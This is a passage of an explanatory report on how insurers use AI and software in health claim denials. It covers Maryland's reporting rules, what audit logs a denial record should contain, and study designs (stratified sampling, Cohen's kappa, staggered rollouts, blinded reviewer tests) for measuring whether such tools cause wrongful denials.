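The Trump administration has recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. KFF thinks such an override could nullify some of the state rules on AI in claims review.

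### Maryland's AI question

Maryland was early in asking insurers about AI in individual denials. Since October 1, 2025, insurers have had to state in their quarterly reports whether they used "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in making an adverse decision, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025). ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* gives January 30, 2026, as the due date for the first report on the new form. The requirement dates from 2025, not from the 2026 law to which Silverboard and colleagues attribute it. That law, in effect since June 2026, lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate an insurer whose adverse decisions increase significantly.

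Maryland doesn't appear to have published any results. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* has eight tabs, none of them on AI. In September 2026 the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) was still calling for more transparency on whether AI was contributing to the rise in denials.

The numbers will be hard to interpret when they come out. Maryland's question covers software tools, which avoids the argument over whether a system like PxDx is AI. But reviewers do nearly all their work on computers, so an insurer that takes the question literally could answer yes for every denial, while one that counts only software that recommends a denial might answer yes for very few. Washington's law requires insurers to report only on AI, so an insurer could report the same code-matching program in Maryland and leave it out in Washington.

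The hospital association wants to know whether insurers use AI to pick claims for review, to apply clinical criteria, to recommend or make the decision, or for something else. That would be much more useful than knowing only whether they use AI, since a tool at any of these points can affect denials.

A count of AI use in denials also needs a count of AI use in approvals. Suppose an insurer used AI in 900 of its 1,000 denials. If it also used AI in 90 percent of its approvals, requests that went through AI were no more likely to be denied than the others. If it used AI in only half of its approvals, requests that went through AI were more likely to be denied, though possibly because the insurer sent its weakest requests to the software.

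Maryland's figures also cover a narrow set of denials. They count adverse decisions, which are findings that care is not medically necessary, appropriate or efficient, so they exclude most paperwork denials. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025) counts 111,426 adverse decisions in the last full year before the AI question. Pharmacy services made up 57 percent and dental care 15 percent, while only 238 decisions concerned nursing facilities. A statewide figure for AI use would therefore mostly describe prescription drug denials. The plans required to report covered about 17 percent of Marylanders under 65.

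Adverse decisions on mental health services rose from 652 in 2023 to 1,627 in 2024, and one company, CareFirst BlueChoice, issued 1,077 of the 2024 total. If insurers had reported their use of AI software in both years, regulators could have checked whether a new tool was introduced at the same time as the increase.

Information on appeals is also limited. Insurers overturned 49.9 percent of the adverse decisions that patients and doctors challenged in 2024, and the hospital association wants them to report whether each reversal came from new information or from reviewing the same evidence again. A 2026 bill would have required that a human review appeals against denials made with AI and that insurers report more data. Its sponsor withdrew it on February 23, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

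Maryland may soon collect data on a wider range of denials. Kwei describes another state agency's proposed regulations, which would collect data on all claims, including denied ones and their codes, though not from ERISA plans. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Draft Work Plan*, a group studying the rise in adverse decisions would recommend standard definitions for state reporting.

### What a denial record should contain

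To explain a denial, an insurer would have to save the following at the time of the decision:

| What to save | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| An identifier linking the request, the claim, resubmissions and appeals | Whether the denial was final |
| Each step, its time, and the employee or program that took it | Who or what decided |
| The version and settings of each claim edit or model | Whether the insurer had recently changed a rule |
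| The software's output, such as a score, predicted date or summary | What the reviewer saw |
| The documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer could have read the evidence |
| The documents on hand, with the time each arrived | Whether the paperwork was complete |
| The text of the rule and who wrote it | Whether the denial followed the rule, and whose policy it was |
| Every stated reason that applied | Whether better paperwork would have led to payment |
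| The outcome of any appeal and the reason for it | Whether the insurer made a mistake or got new information |

In the back operation example, suppose the insurer refuses the claim, saying there is no evidence of physiotherapy. The saved record shows that a language model summarized the file on Friday, the physiotherapy notes arrived on Monday, and the reviewer opened only the summary on Tuesday. The hospital made no mistake. A person made the decision, but the summary was out of date and the insurer's process let the reviewer rely on it. Without the arrival times, the denial would look like a case of missing paperwork, which it would have been if the notes had arrived on Wednesday.

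Insurers probably hold many of these items already, but in different systems. Even with Michigan's unusually detailed log, people could still dispute who had decided a case. Insurers would need to save the same information for approvals so that they could be compared with denials.

Changes to settings need a separate log that records the date of each change, who approved it and any savings forecast behind it. If EviCore raised its threshold for one client on May 1, for example, an auditor could compare that client's denials in April and May.

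Keeping such logs would be a big change for some companies. Mello and colleagues found that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are, and that one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools. If a company updates a model without keeping the old version, nobody can later find out what it would have recommended on the day of a disputed denial.

### What review times can prove

Review times can show that nobody read a file, but even a long review time doesn't prove that somebody did. If a log shows that a medical director signed 50 denials in 10 seconds without opening a record, the director didn't read the records. If a file was open for eight minutes, the director may have studied it or may have been doing something else.

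A short review can be adequate, since an examiner needs only a few seconds to see that a claim is a duplicate. A reviewer could also spend ten minutes on a claim and still decide it wrongly because the summary left out the patient's physiotherapy.

Averages make review times harder to interpret. If a doctor signs 95 denials at two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of another five, the average is about 32 seconds, even though none of the 100 reviews took about that long. The share of files that nobody opened and separate times for approvals and denials would be more informative.

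Comparing review times separately for accepted and rejected recommendations can still mislead. Reviewers might take 20 seconds when they accept a recommended denial and six minutes when they reject one. They could be accepting recommendations by default, or the denials they accept could be the obvious ones. If a regulator set a minimum review time, an insurer could meet it by leaving files open. Review times also can't show whether a reviewer used the "independent medical judgment" that Arizona's law calls for.

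### Drawing a sample of denials

With good records, an investigator could look up who or what made a decision and what reason the insurer gave, but would still have to judge who erred. To measure the mix, researchers would have to answer all four questions from the first section for every denial they sample. That includes correct denials, whose causes the federal audit of 2019 denials didn't trace.

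The researchers would start with a full list of denials from several insurers, including those no one appealed. They would keep refused authorizations separate from denied claims and set aside duplicates of claims already paid. Then they would draw files at random.

For each file, a billing specialist and, where necessary, a clinician would review the plan's rules and the documents the insurer had when it decided. They wouldn't see the insurer's stated reason, any later reversal or whether software was involved. Someone who knows an algorithm refused a claim might look harder for a mistake. After recording whether the request met the rules and what was missing, the reviewers could look at any documents that arrived later. If those documents changed their answer, the first denial may have been reasonable. Finally, the researchers would add software information from the logs and trace each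 rule to the insurer, employer or government program that set it.

Two reviewers should assess each file independently, so that the study can report how often they agree. Simple agreement can be deceptive. Suppose each of two reviewers calls 15 of 100 denials wrongful, and they agree on 90 files: 10 wrongful and 80 correct. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 74.5 percent of the files (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

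κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.61 here is respectable but less impressive than the 90 percent raw agreement, because the two reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 20 files that at least one of them called wrongful. A low kappa for one type of denial may mean that the rule is unclear, as when an insurer requires "conservative treatment" without defining it. The study should report those cases as unclear instead of forcing them into a category.

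The number of files depends on how precise the answer has to be. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the sample needed for a margin of error *E* is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here *p* is the share being measured. A value of 0.5 gives the largest sample, so it is the safe choice when the share is unknown. For a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is 0.9604 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,067 files.

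A sample of 1,067 files is enough for an overall figure, but not for the smaller groups. If 5 percent of denials are for lack of medical necessity, the sample will include only about 53 of them, and their margin of error will be over 13 percentage points. If 30 percent of those 53 began with a software recommendation, the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 42 percent. Researchers would have to draw more than 21,000 denials at random to get 1,067 medical necessity denials.

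It is much cheaper to sample each group separately. The table uses KFF's shares of stated reasons in the marketplace data as if they were shares of denials, and compares a simple random sample with one that takes 400 files from each group:

| Stated reason | Share | Files in a random sample of 1,067 | Margin | Margin with 400 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical necessity | 5% | 53 | ±13.5 points | ±4.9 points |
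| No authorization or referral | 9% | 96 | ±10.0 | ±4.9 |
| Excluded service | 13% | 139 | ±8.3 | ±4.9 |
| Administrative | 25% | 267 | ±6.0 | ±4.9 |
| Everything else | 48% | 512 | ±4.3 | ±4.9 |

The second design samples 2,000 files in total. Its overall margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of the same size, but researchers learn far more about the rare groups.

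They then have to weight each group by its share of all denials. Suppose 30 percent of medical necessity denials and 10 percent of all others are wrongful. Medical necessity denials make up a fifth of the 2,000 files but only 5 percent of all denials. A plain average of the files would give a wrongful denial rate of 14 percent, but the correct figure is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10, or 11 percent.

This method can work even though insurers' reason codes are unreliable. If an insurer labels a medical denial as a request for records, as UMR allegedly did, the file ends up in a different group, but reviewers can still classify it correctly. The method only requires knowing the size of each group. The large differences between insurers are a bigger problem. A study of 2,000 files from two companies would give precise results for those two but reveal little about the others, so sampling fewer files from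 each of many insurers would be better.

### Testing whether software changed the outcome

A sample can show how often software took part in denials, but not how many of those denials would have happened without it, because each request went through only one process. To estimate that number, researchers need to compare similar requests reviewed with and without the software.

An insurer could measure a tool's effect on denials by introducing it in one region in January, a second in April and a third in July, in random order. Suppose the denial rate in the first region rises from 10 to 13 percent after January, while in the other two it rises from 10 to 11 percent. Something other than the tool probably raised the rate by one percentage point in all three regions, so the tool's estimated effect is two points. If the second region's rate rises by a similar amount after April, the evidence that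 the tool caused the increase is stronger.

This works only if the insurer changes nothing else on the same dates. It would not have worked when naviHealth arrived at UnitedHealthcare, because much more than the software changed. Researchers should also count requests per member. Doctors may stop asking for care they expect the insurer to refuse, as some may have done under WISeR, and a denial rate doesn't count those patients.

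An insurer can also run a tool on each request without showing its prediction or recommendation to the reviewers who decide. Independent clinicians can then examine the cases in which the tool and the reviewers disagree. CVS's 2019 test skipped this independent review and treated its own staff's decisions as correct.

An unseen run would also provide a baseline for a tool like nH Predict. If 15 percent of stays end on the predicted day when reviewers can't see the prediction, and 35 percent do when they can, the 20-point difference suggests that reviewers are following the tool. Measuring this influence requires both figures, because predictions can't influence reviewers who don't see them.

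The most direct test is to give reviewers the same files with and without the software's output. Suppose 400 old requests each go to two reviewers, chosen at random, and only one of them sees the output:

| | Refused without output | Approved without output |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with output** | 60 | 40 |
| **Approved with output** | 16 | 284 |

Reviewers refuse 100 requests with the tool's output and 76 without it, so the tool raises the refusal rate from 19 to 25 percent. The decisions differ on 56 requests, with 40 refused only with the output and 16 only without it. Reviewers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the software, but if that were the only cause, the 56 requests should divide about evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

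An independent panel would also have to judge the files to find out whether the extra refusals are mistakes. If most of the 40 requests met the rules, the tool is causing wrongful denials, but if few did, it is helping reviewers catch requests that the plan doesn't cover.

The same method could test whether reviewers check AI summaries against the full file. Some reviewers would get a good summary, some a summary that omits the physiotherapy, and some only the full file. Those given a summary could also open the full file, so if the group with the faulty summary refused the operation much more often, they probably weren't checking. Because the requests are old, no patient would lose care. However, reviewers may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study and have no queue of other cases waiting.

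No published study appears to have used any of these designs on insurance reviewers. Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce". UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of its automatic authorization model may have come closest, but the size of the effect isn't public. Brown University's research on WISeR measures the effect of the whole program, not just the software.

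### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Reviewing the files would take fairly little work. If two people each spent half an hour on every file, reviewing 2,000 files would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. A language model could do a first reading of many more files, provided people checked a random sample of its answers. Building the logs would take more work, especially at a company with hundreds of tools, so an insurer could begin with the tools that affect expensive care or large numbers of claims.

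Privacy is a more serious concern, because the reviewers would have to read medical records. Government auditors already read such records, and researchers could work inside an insurer's own system with names removed. KFF points out that the main federal law on medical privacy covers insurers and providers but not technology companies that obtain health data, so a study would need strict limits on where the files go. Very small published counts can also identify people. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company made only three adverse decisions on nursing facility care in Maryland in 2024, and splitting them by AI use could reveal too much about a patient. Regulators could see such figures without publishing them.

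Insurers have already raised trade secrets in court, as State Farm did in Alabama, and UnitedHealth can withhold its source code in the Lokken case. But none of the experiments above requires source code. Researchers need to know which version of the software the insurer used and what it produced, and they need permission to run the comparison.

A better argument for keeping some rules confidential is that a few providers might enter false diagnosis codes if they knew exactly which codes an insurer's software accepts for a test. But Medicare publishes many of its own coding edits despite that risk, and insurers could show their rules to a regulator without releasing them to everyone who sends a bill.
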